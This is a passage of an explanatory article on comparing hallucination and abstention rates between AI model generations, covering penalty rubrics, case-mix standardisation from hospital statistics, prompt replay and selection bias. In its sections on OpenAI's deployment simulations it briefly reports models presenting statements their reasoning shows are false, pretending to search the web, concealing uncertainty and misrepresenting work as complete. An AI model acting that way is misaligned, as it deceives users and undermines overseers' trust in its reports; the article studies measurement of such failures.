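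| Older → newer model | *d*′ | Readiness to act |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 1.27 → 1.32 | 0.49 → 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 1.37 → 1.78 | 0.13 → 0.47 |

The newer DeepSeek model was hardly any better than the older one at telling the two versions apart; it was mainly more willing to act. Its rate of acting when it should have abstained, calculated backward from the formulas, rose from roughly 44% to 54%. GPT-5.5 was clearly better than GPT-5.4 at telling the versions apart, but it was also more willing to act, so its rate of wrongly acting rose from about 29% to 34%. Anyone who looked only at these rates would wrongly conclude that both newer models had become worse at judging when to abstain.

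A model's caution can also change without any new training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) added signals for high or low confidence to the internal activations of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as it answered multiple-choice questions made from SimpleQA. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest low-confidence signal to 7.0% with the strongest high-confidence signal, while accuracy among attempts fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. These figures imply that the share of all questions answered wrongly roughly tripled, from 14% to 43%, although the researchers had not removed any facts from the model.

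A model's abstentions may also reflect less information than the model has. In the same study, GPT-4o got 63.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it skipped 56.6% of them, yet its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. Its answer probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers much better than its abstentions did. On calibration questions, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. The prompt may explain part of the gap, since it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option, and some abstentions may have been attempts to identify those questions.

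### Telling the model what a mistake costs

An open rubric tries to give both models the same criterion by stating the scoring rule in the question. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is positive only when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

A penalty of 1 gives the net score, under which a model should answer only when its confidence is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% at a penalty of 3 and 90% at a penalty of 9. With no penalty, the model should always guess. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence, so by this formula it behaved as if the penalty were about 3.3.

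Penalties for errors date back at least to Chow, but testers have usually applied them afterward, without telling the model. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested what happens when the model knows. They gave four models the SimpleQA questions without a rubric and then with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. (They worded each penalty as an equivalent partial credit for abstaining.)

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, no rubric | Net score, told the penalty is 1 |
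|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 71% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 50% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 49% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 46% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The instruction to guess made a large difference only for Claude, whose accuracy rose from 37% to 46%. Without a rubric, Claude had declined about a third of the questions, compared with 7% or fewer for the others. The instruction cut its accuracy gap to GPT-5 from 12 points to 4, so about two thirds of the original gap reflected willingness to answer rather than knowledge.

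Without a rubric, Claude's net score was slightly ahead of GPT-5's, which was slightly ahead of Grok's. When the models were given a rubric stating the penalty, the order reversed. Grok gained the most, probably because it had been guessing on nearly everything and could guess less once the penalty was stated. The gaps without a rubric are small enough that chance may explain some of them, and Kalai and colleagues caution that they ran all the models at default settings and did not adjust for cost. Still, a ranking by net score clearly depends on whether the models are told the penalty.

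At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A score is positive only when the share of right answers among attempts exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so each model must have been right on fewer than 75% of its attempts at a penalty of 3 and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. In all cases but one, the models responded to the instructions by abstaining more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough to avoid negative scores.

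Stating the rubric also changes whether reducing hallucinations improves a model's score. Without a stated rubric, the filter that withheld inconsistent answers lowered Grok's accuracy from 49% to 36%. With the zero-penalty rubric, a version of the filter that picked the better of two answers raised accuracy from 49% to 51%. Kalai and colleagues found that filtering improved all four models' scores at every stated penalty.

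Using several penalties also gives several points on a risk-coverage curve without confidence scores. This would suit comparisons between generations of commercial models, provided both models change their attempt rate when the penalty changes, which some may not do. Zhang and colleagues found that TruthRL's attempt rate barely moved even when they retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining.

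### Whether stated penalties predict ordinary use

Users rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a mistake would do, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so for most people a model's default behavior matters more than its best behavior under a rubric. A tester can still compare defaults by weighing the harm of wrong answers against the benefit of right ones, as with o1 and o3. Without a rubric, GPT-5 answered 49% of questions correctly and 44% incorrectly, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% correctly and 30% incorrectly. GPT-5's default is better for users if a wrong answer does less than about nine tenths as much harm as a right answer does good, and Claude's is better above that. This comparison can be made without telling the models the penalty, but it can't show how either would behave if told.

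Forced guesses don't reflect a model's normal behavior, and the wording of an instruction can greatly affect the results. When Kumaran and colleagues told models to abstain below a stated confidence level, the prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the required confidence was 100%. If two generations respond differently to a single prompt, the newer one may just understand that wording better, so testers should try several wordings on both models.

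The worst-case bounds are a partial check on whether forcing a model to answer changes the answers it already gave. If the model keeps those answers and only adds guesses, it cannot get fewer questions right. o4-mini's accuracy fell from 20.6% to 20.2% when it had to answer, but a difference this small is probably variation between runs.

Unreliable confidence is a more serious problem for open rubrics than for risk-coverage curves. A curve only requires confidence to rank answers in the right order, whereas a model following a rubric has to compare its actual chance of being right with a threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate component to estimate whether answers from Qwen3-14B, an open model, were correct, and released only those above a required confidence level. On questions from TriviaQA, the training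 dataset, the system answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate, while a simpler confidence filter answered 20.2% with a 23.0% error rate. On another dataset, NQ-Open, it again beat the filter but scored below a system that always abstained, so an improvement in abstention on one test may not carry over to another.

### Questions that no model should answer

All of these methods assume that each question has a right answer, but many real questions do not have one as the user asks them. For example, if a dog's medicine is prescribed per kilogram, a model can't work out the right dose unless the owner mentions the dog's weight. Forcing a model to answer a question that leaves out such information would measure nothing useful.

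*AbstentionBench* contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, or depend on personal opinion. Others omit necessary details, are unclear about what the user wants, or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains.

Among the 20 models in the study, which date from 2025 or earlier, size had almost no effect on recall. Llama models with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters had similar recall. Training for reasoning lowered recall. In two reasoning models, it was 24% lower on average than in the ordinary models they were built from. Giving one of the reasoning models more time to think raised its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell.

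A drop in recall could mean that the reasoning models are worse at recognizing unanswerable questions, or that they recognize them and answer anyway. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers, and a system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without causing many more needless abstentions. A later study, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), also found that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. *AbstentionBench*, however, expresses doubt that a prompt can fix what it describes as an inability to reason about uncertainty.

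Hedged replies complicate all these comparisons. AbstentionBench counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids a direct answer by expressing uncertainty, adding caveats or answering only part of the question. A grader on a test like SimpleQA could mark some of these replies as wrong. Outsiders can't redo AbstentionBench's grading because its public data contain summary scores rather than a label for each reply. A tester who has the replies can calculate the results twice, counting hedged replies first as attempts and then as abstentions, to see whether the newer model is ahead both times.

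## Adjusting for a changed mix of prompts

Most of the comparisons so far gave both models the same questions, but in live use the old model answered what people asked before the launch, and the new one answers what they ask afterward. If the later questions are harder, the new model can have a higher error rate than the old model even though it does better on every kind of question.

### Why traffic changes along with the model

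People tend to give harder work to a model they trust more. A lawyer who stopped asking an older chatbot for case citations because it invented them may try again after an upgrade. New features also bring new uses, such as asking about the contents of long reports once a model accepts files. Many products route prompts between models, for example by sending simple requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. A new routing rule can then change both models' error rates even though neither model has changed.

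OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case in which users route prompts between models themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model in July 2026, has strict cybersecurity safeguards that can interfere with harmless requests, so ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, let users retry a prompt on a less capable model. The retried prompt and any error in the answer then count toward the less capable model's statistics instead of Sol's.

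Some changes in traffic have nothing to do with the model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI mention world events, seasonal habits, new third-party tools and changes to the privacy rules that affect which conversations a company may analyze. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT, including some forms of false statement. For the median category, the weekly rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, but the reverse was true for the categories that varied most. OpenAI also changed the models' system prompts during those weeks, so users were not the only cause of the variation. Still, a company that compares live error rates just before and just after a launch may mostly be measuring ordinary week-to-week variation.

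### A better model with a higher error rate

Suppose that 80% of the old model's prompts are easy and 20% are hard, and that it makes errors on 2% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. The new model receives equal numbers of easy and hard prompts and makes errors on 1.5% of the easy ones and 15% of the hard ones. Its overall error rate is 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 15% = 8.25%, which is 47% higher than the old model's, although its error rate is a quarter lower on each kind of prompt.

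Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It disappears when both models have the same mix:

| | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (80% easy, 20% hard) | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| New mix (50% easy, 50% hard) | 11% | 8.25% |

Comparing the two figures within either row is fair, and both rows show a 25% improvement. The misleading comparison is between the top left and bottom right figures.

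Direct standardisation calculates a row of this table. The tester chooses a standard mix in which each kind of prompt *k* has a share *m*ₖ, and combines these shares with each model's own error rate on that kind, *r*ₖ:

Directly standardised rate = Σ *m*ₖ*r*ₖ

With the old mix as the standard, the new model's rate is 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.2%.

Indirect standardisation leaves the new model's traffic as it is and asks how many errors a reference model would have made on it. If the new model received *n*ₖ prompts of each kind, and the reference model's error rate on that kind is *s*ₖ, then

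Indirectly standardised ratio = observed errors / Σ *n*ₖ*s*ₖ

On 10,000 prompts, the new model makes 825 errors. The old model would have made 5,000 × 2% + 5,000 × 20% = 1,100. The ratio of new to old errors is 0.75.

The change in the raw rate splits into two parts, as the change caused by abstention does. The harder mix of prompts adds about 4.7 percentage points and better answers subtract about 2.1, leaving the observed rise of 2.65.

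Both rows show a 25% improvement only because the new model is better by the same proportion on both kinds of prompt. A new model with error rates of 1% on easy prompts and 22% on hard ones would have a lower overall error rate than its predecessor on the old mix (5.2% versus 5.6%) but a higher one on the new mix (11.5% versus 11%). Both results are correct, and no statistical method can determine which one to use, so the developer has to state the mix it used or, better, publish the error rate for each kind of prompt.

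### When to use which method

Both methods are much older than language models. Health researchers use them to compare death rates at hospitals whose patients differ in age and illness. They call the make-up of a hospital's patients its "case mix."

Direct standardisation needs a reliable rate for every group at every hospital. Pouw, Peelen and colleagues (2013) point out in *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio* that a group of five patients can easily have a death rate of 0% by luck. An empty group causes a bigger problem, because it adds nothing to the hospital's total. In *Direct risk standardisation*, Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell (2013) imagine a hospital with death rates of 20% for children, 10% for adults and 20% for elderly patients. A second hospital takes no children, and its rates for adults and elderly patients are 12% and 24%, both a fifth higher than the first hospital's.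 If the three groups make up 25%, 50% and 25% of patients nationally, the first hospital's standardised rate is 15% and the second's is only 12%. Rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 100% raises the second hospital's rate to 16%, but this is only 7% higher than the first hospital's rate, instead of 20%.

A developer would have the same problem if it released a new model only in English at first and compared it with an old model that had answered in 40 languages.

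Indirect standardisation is easier to use with little data. It needs the new model's total errors and its mix of prompts. The error rate for each kind of prompt comes from the reference model, for which months of graded answers may be available. A developer could calculate the ratio within days of a launch.

The ratio is safe for comparing a new model with the old one if the old one is the reference, since that is the comparison in the second row of the table. It isn't safe for ranking several models against each other. Suppose two companies release equally good models, each with error rates of 1% on easy prompts and 20% on hard ones. The first company's users send the 80/20 mix, so its model makes 4.8 errors per 100 prompts where the reference model would make 5.6, a ratio of 0.86. The second company's users send equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, so its model makes 10.5 errors where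 the reference would make 11, a ratio of 0.95. The first model seems better because its users send a larger share of easy prompts, on which both models beat the reference.

Hospital ratios, which researchers multiply by 100, can be much more misleading. In an example from Pouw and colleagues, two hospitals have the same death rates, 3% for urgent patients and 4% for others, while the national rates are 6% and 2%. The hospital where 20% of patients are urgent gets a ratio of 136, apparently far worse than average, while the one where 80% are urgent gets 61.

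Real hospitals differ less than this. When Pouw and colleagues gave 61 Dutch hospitals the same average share of urgent patients, the ratios changed by between −2.6% and +5.5%, and the five best and five worst hospitals stayed the same. However, *Quantifying the Potential Bias when Directly Comparing Standardised Mortality Ratios*, a study of units for very premature babies, found some pairs whose ratios differed by over 20% because of this bias, although their mixes of patients were very similar. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* shows mathematically that changing the reference, and with it the expected death rates, can also reverse the order of two hospitals, even when one is plainly better. Likewise, the order of five language models on a chart of such ratios could change when the publisher picks a new reference model.

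### Adjusting for many features at once

Real prompts differ in more than difficulty. Sorting them by 20 topics, 10 languages, 5 levels of obscurity and whether the question has a false premise already gives 2,000 categories, many of them containing no prompts. Nicholl and colleagues applied a model with over 5,000 combinations of variables to 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals, and every hospital had combinations with no patients.

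Regression gets around this by assuming that the features combine in a regular way. A logistic regression, the usual choice, predicts the probability *p* of an error from features *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

The tester fits the coefficients to the old model's graded answers, then predicts the old model's chance of error on each prompt that the new model received. The sum of these chances is the expected number of errors, and dividing the new model's observed number of errors by this sum gives an indirectly standardised ratio. For a direct comparison, the tester fits a separate formula to each model's answers and averages each formula's predictions over the same set of prompts.

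Nicholl and colleagues propose a compromise. They fit one regression to all hospitals together, sort the patients into about ten groups by predicted risk, and apply direct standardisation to those groups. With ten groups instead of 5,000, empty groups are far less likely. Two of the eight worst hospitals under ordinary direct standardisation were not among the worst 40 under the new method. But the method is exact only if everyone in a group has the same risk. A question about an obscure date and a question with a false premise might both have a 20% chance of error and so fall in the same group, but a new model may have improved on only one of them.

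Reweighting makes the same adjustment without predicting errors. The tester weights each of the new model's prompts by the share of such prompts in the old traffic divided by their share in the new traffic. In the two-kind example, easy prompts get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and hard ones 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the weighted error rate is again 4.2%. When there are many features, the tester can train a classifier to estimate the probability *e* that a prompt comes from the old period rather than the new one. If the two samples are equally large, the prompt's weight is *e*/(1 − *e*).

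Reweighting makes the estimate noisier, since a few prompts now count for a lot. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². With the weights above, 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 735. If only 5% of the new prompts were easy, those 50 would have a weight of 16 each, and the effective sample size would be about 78.

In the extreme case, one period has a kind of prompt that the other lacks. If the old traffic included no uploaded files, for example, it can't be used to measure how often the old model would have misread them. Reweighting makes this gap obvious, because there are no prompts of that kind to weight. Regression is riskier because it will still produce an estimate by extrapolating from other prompts. It is more honest to compare the models only on the kinds of prompt that both received, and to state how much of the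 traffic this leaves out.

A tester can also use weights to study rare errors. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations that are likely to contain errors, then using weights to correct for the skewed sample.

### How adjustment can make a comparison worse

Hospital statisticians have found that an imperfect adjustment can be worse than none. Adjustment relies on a risk factor having the same meaning everywhere, and if it doesn't, the adjusted figures can be more misleading than the raw ones. Jon Nicholl named this problem the "constant risk fallacy".

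*Evidence of methodological bias in hospital standardised mortality ratios* (Mohammed, Deeks and colleagues, 2009) describes two ways this happens. The first is uneven recording. In the paper's example, two identical hospitals each have 7,000 patients and 1,500 deaths, so the raw comparison is fair. But one hospital often fails to record patients' other illnesses, which makes its patients look healthier than they are. The adjustment therefore lowers its expected number of deaths to 743, and its ratio comes out at 202 instead of 100.

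The second is a factor that indicates different levels of risk in different places. Emergency patients usually have a high risk of death. If a hospital admits many people with minor injuries as emergencies, the formula predicts many deaths among them, and the hospital gets credit when they survive. *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) gives the example of diabetes. If diabetes is deadlier in Glasgow than elsewhere, adjusting for its average effect makes Glasgow's hospitals look worse than they are.

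Mohammed and colleagues then checked four English hospitals for these problems by testing whether each risk factor had the same relation to death at each hospital as in the national formula. Sex and social deprivation did, but emergency admission raised the odds of death by 38% to 355% more than the formula allowed for. The share of emergency patients who went home the same day also varied, from about 10% to 20%, which suggests that the hospitals had different policies on whom to admit.

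The academics behind the English ratios replied that the size of the effect is what matters. In *Monitoring mortality*, Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009) called the example of the two identical hospitals extreme and artificial. In a comment on their 2011 article, *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, they wrote that recording practices had a more modest effect within a given year than critics suspected. They regard the ratio as a screening tool, for which the difference between 118 and 122 does not matter. In *Hospital standardized mortality ratios*, they found that varying the method changed most hospitals' ratios only slightly, though it could move a significant minority across the line that marks a hospital as unusual.

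This defense is reasonable for finding hospitals that need a closer look. It helps less when a developer wants to announce a 10% improvement, because a few points then matter. The defenders also agree that recording can distort a trend over time, which is more like comparing successive models. Bottle, Jarman and Aylin (2011), in *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, examined Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that became notorious for poor care. Its ratio fell steadily from a peak of 138 in early 2006, while its raw death rate rose slightly until early 2008. The ratio fell at first because the expected number of deaths rose. The average score for patients' other illnesses went from 2.8 to 4.7 in two years, and Bottle and colleagues think better recording is a likelier reason than sicker patients.

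The same thing could happen with prompts. Suppose a model does not change, has the error rates of the old model above, and keeps receiving 80% easy and 20% hard prompts. If the company upgrades the classifier that labels prompts, and the new version labels a quarter of the easy ones as hard, the recorded mix becomes 60% easy and 40% hard. The expected error rate rises to 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%, while the observed rate is still 5.6%, so the ratio of 0.61 looks like a 39% improvement. If the new classifier instead labeled half of the hard prompts as easy, the expected rate would be 3.8% and the model would appear to have become 47% worse.

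The prompts under a topic label can also change while the label stays the same. Prompts labeled "law" might be mostly requests for definitions of terms one year and mostly requests for precedents the next. Adjusting for topic would then treat two very different sets of questions as equal.

Mistakes about which cases to include may do even more damage. *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* compared hospital billing codes with patients' full records. When the right patients were included but their risk factors were badly coded, adjusted death rates still had a correlation of 0.91 with the correct rates. When the codes were also used to decide which patients had sepsis, the correlation fell to 0.09. In an error study, the tester must similarly decide which conversations count as factual. If the tester includes only those in which the model made a factual claim,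 the sample depends partly on the model's own behavior.

Even with perfect records, adjustment would not account for risk factors that nobody measured. *Evaluating non-randomised intervention studies* tested four strategies for case-mix adjustment and found that none removed the bias adequately, whether the control patients were from the same period or an earlier one. Lilford and Pronovost therefore warn against treating any difference that remains after adjustment as a difference in quality.

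One of their objections is weaker for language models. They estimate that good care could prevent only about one in 20 hospital deaths, so most of the deaths in a mortality ratio are beyond the hospital's control. But a false statement from a model is nearly always the model's failure.

### Choosing the features

Mohammed and colleagues suggest identifying unsafe risk factors by asking whether the recorded value would change if the same patient went to a different hospital. Age would not change, but a list of other illnesses might. For prompts, the question is whether the label would change if the same prompt went to the other model. A feature is useful only if its label would stay the same and it also predicts errors.

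- **Topic** passes if the label comes from the user's message alone. If the classifier also reads the answer, a model that wanders off the subject changes its own case mix.
- **How well known the subject is** can come from an outside measure, such as the number of visits to a person's Wikipedia page in the year before the question.
- **Language** is easy to record, although it may stand for different kinds of user as a product spreads to new countries.
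- **Recency** should mean the time between the event and the question. The time between the event and the end of a model's training data depends on the model, and adjusting for it would hide the benefit of more up-to-date training.
- **False premises** need a judge who sees only the prompt. If the label depended on whether the model objected, a model that was good at noticing false premises would appear to receive more of them, and so would get credit for a harder mix.

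It also helps to label the prompts from both periods together, using the same version of the same classifier. The classifier will still make mistakes, but it will make the same ones for both models. *Index Blood Tests and National Early Warning Scores within 24 Hours* makes a similar case for adjusting hospital death rates with blood test results, because two identical patients will usually get the same result at any hospital.

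The adjustment should exclude anything the model itself causes. The clearest example is whether it answered a question. In the SimpleQA run OpenAI published in 2025, GPT-5-mini's overall error rate was 49 points lower than o4-mini's. Counting only the questions each model answered would shrink the gap to 22 points, because it ignores the errors GPT-5-mini avoided by declining to answer.

The same goes for whether the model searched the web, how many turns the conversation lasted and whether the user complained. Answer length also depends on the model, but it needs separate treatment. Bottle and colleagues give a medical parallel. Repeat operations are riskier than first ones, but if a surgeon has to operate again because the first attempt went badly, adjusting for the repeat makes allowance for a risk the surgeon created.

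If the newer model makes fewer errors because it has learned to search the web more often, that is a real improvement. But if the company turned search on for only one of the models, search access is a test condition that the tester should make the same for both.

### Replaying the same prompts through both models

A developer can avoid the need for adjustment by taking one random sample of real prompts and giving every prompt to both models. The mix of prompts is then identical, including in features that nobody recorded. A hospital has to rely on adjustment because it can't treat the same patient twice.

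OpenAI now does something close to this. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has started to simulate a model's deployment as part of its pre-release safety review. Williams and colleagues randomly sample user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations with the old model, after removing identifying details. They delete everything after each sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model to see whether the simulation predicted its behavior correctly.

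The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series. One of its categories, "fabricated facts", covers only cases where the model's reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue and the model presents it as true anyway. In live use, GPT-5.2 did this 268 times per 100,000 replies. The replay gave a predicted rate of 127 for GPT-5.4, about half that of GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 322.

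To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the conversations and the model are the same, any gap between the replayed rate and the live rate must come from differences between the test setup and the real product, or from chance. The gap between GPT-5.4's replayed rates on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own shows the effect of changed traffic. Across the 20 categories, the setup caused the largest errors. The worst forecast was for GPT-5.4 using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web, which happened 21 times as often as forecast. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

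That factor is one of the few direct measurements of how much a change in conversations can matter between two consecutive models. It comes from the worst of 20 categories, some of them very uncommon, so chance may account for part of it. A shift half that size would still far outweigh the 30% improvements developers often announce.

The failed forecast for fabricated facts also shows why both models need to go through the replay, since comparing 127 with 268 means comparing a simulated rate with a live one. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through both models and compared the two simulated rates. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often and misrepresented work as complete about 30% less often. It also reported an increase in fabricated facts, which it does not consider high-risk because the rate is very low and the grader for this category is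 imprecise.

Comparing two simulations removes errors in the setup only if those errors affect both models equally. When OpenAI checked simulated rates for GPT-5.5 against live ones, the median category in this group was off by a factor of 1.5, so a 10% difference between models depends heavily on the errors being equal. OpenAI also could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

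Replaying old conversations is a form of direct standardisation to the old mix of prompts, so it can't include uses that begin with the new model. After the launch, the developer can fill in the other row of the table by sending a sample of the new prompts to the old model, if the old model still runs. The developer should make both comparisons if the new model has improved more on some kinds of prompt than on others.

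Long conversations are harder to replay. In a sample taken from the fifth turn, the old model wrote the first four replies. The new model may have to continue from a false statement it would never have made, or follow up on a question it would have answered better the first time. The user's fifth message is also a reaction to the old model. If that message complains about an error, the old model has already failed in that conversation, so including the prompt biases the comparison against the old model.

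Replaying only opening messages avoids this problem but misses errors that build up over a conversation. A model could instead play the user and continue each conversation, but the simulated user may not behave realistically. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts. Their measurement of changed traffic also covers part of the problem, because the two sets of conversations differed both in what users asked and in which model had written the earlier replies.

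Correct answers and search results also change over time. A question about "yesterday's match" has a different answer three months later, so the tester has to give both models the original date and, ideally, the original search results. When a model uses tools that change files or send requests, another model can simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues did this for coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the simulator had access to the original code and past tool results, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that access.

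The sample never covers all traffic. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Researchers outside the company cannot see any of this traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations through three GPT-5 models. Estimates from these replays were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time.

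## Test prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them

A good model will answer most real prompts correctly, so a random sample of them contains few errors to study. Developers therefore also test new models on prompts that an earlier model got wrong. Such a test can favor the newer model even though both models answer the same prompts.

### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI collects ChatGPT conversations in which users of its earlier models reported a factual error, removes identifying details and has newer models answer them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers OpenAI's September 2026 flagship model, reports the share of these new responses that contain any factual error and how often the model repeats the error that the user flagged.

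The repetition rate can fall even if the overall error rate does not. For example, the chatbot that gave three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday never repeated an error, but every answer was false. A low repetition rate therefore indicates reliability only if the overall error rate is also low.

OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged errors, especially at very low reasoning settings. It warns that the test conversations are unusually prone to hallucination, so error rates on them "should not be interpreted as hallucination rates observed in production".

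The system card gives these results in a chart, without the number of conversations. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%, but does not specify whether it uses the flagged conversations. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, which raised the implied improvement from 66% to 79%, and had changed them back by the next evening. OpenAI told Forlini that it had made fixes so that the launch figures were its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card has "barely any details" on the benchmark.

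OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, reports that the model made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts in areas like medicine, law and finance. OpenAI also compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.2 on flagged prompts, and found that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false and its responses 18% less likely to contain any error.

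In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported that an updated GPT-5.6 Sol had cut error rates by roughly another 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The two reductions on flagged conversations can be combined only if both comparisons used the same conversations, grader, error measure and version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI updated in between. Combined, they would leave 0.627 × 0.4, or about 25%, of GPT-5.3 Instant's errors. The Astra card notes that figures for older models may come from later versions of them. In the card's section on safety tests, OpenAI adds that datasets and graders change, so readers should generally not compare scores across system cards.

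### Errors that would not have happened again

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of its errors are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of error on every prompt, and it answers 10,000 prompts and gets 1,000 wrong. If a tester gives it those 1,000 prompts again, it will fail on only about 100 of them. Its error rate will have dropped from 100% to about 10%, which looks like a 90% improvement even though the model hasn't changed.

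Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A new model that is no better than the old one would show the same false improvement if the tester compared its answers with the old model's original errors. The tester can avoid this by also rerunning the old model. Both models would then make about 100 errors, so the new one would not appear better.

OpenAI's comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol probably passes this test. The company reports how the gap between the two models varies with the reasoning setting, so it presumably generated new answers from both.

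### Errors that the newer model does not share

Rerunning the old model doesn't make the comparison fair if its errors are consistent. Suppose the old model always fails on the same 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts, and the new model always fails on a different 1,000. The models are equally good, but on the old model's failures, the old model is wrong every time the tester reruns it and the new model is never wrong. If the tester had collected the new model's failures instead, the results would be reversed.

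Most real errors are somewhere between pure luck and complete consistency. Let each model have its own chance of error on each prompt. Across all prompts, suppose that both models' chances have the same average *m* and the same variance *v*, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*. A tester keeps the prompts on which the old model failed once, then runs both models on them. Their expected error rates are:

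Older model: *m* + *v*/*m*

Newer model: *m* + *ρv*/*m*

The formulas follow from how the tester selects prompts. A prompt on which the old model fails 40% of the time is four times as likely to get into the test as one on which it fails 10% of the time. The old model's expected error rate on the selected prompts is therefore the average of its squared failure probabilities, *m*² + *v*, divided by *m*. The new model's expected error rate is the average product of the two models' failure probabilities, *m*² + *ρv*, also divided by *m*.

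The gap between the two rates is (1 − *ρ*)*v*/*m*. It is zero if errors are pure luck (*v* = 0) or if both models find exactly the same prompts difficult (*ρ* = 1). In every row of this table, both models have an overall error rate of 10%:

| How the models fail | Older model, rerun | Newer model | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10% | 10% | None |
| Always, on the same prompts | 100% | 100% | None |
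| Partly at random, with a correlation of 0.5 | 40% | 25% | 37.5% |
| Always, on different prompts | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The third row assumes that the old model repeats its failures 40% of the time. With these invented but plausible figures, two equally good models appear to differ by about as much as GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.3 Instant did on flagged conversations. OpenAI's 37.3% may still reflect a real improvement, but the number alone isn't enough to show that it does.

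How biased the test is depends on which models made the flagged errors. OpenAI says only that they were its "prior models". If many of the errors came from GPT-5.3 Instant, the test was biased against that model. If they came from much older models, the bias is probably smaller, because neither of the models being compared made them. Some bias could remain, since GPT-5.3 Instant might share more weaknesses with those older models than GPT-5.5 Instant does.

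OpenAI's other results allow a rough check of whether selecting past failures gives newer models a large advantage. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: the flagged conversations, difficult high-stakes prompts, and prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. If the advantage were large, newer models should improve more on the flagged set than on the representative one. In the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate fell by roughly 60% on all three sets. The error rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, fell by roughly 30% on the flagged and representative sets.

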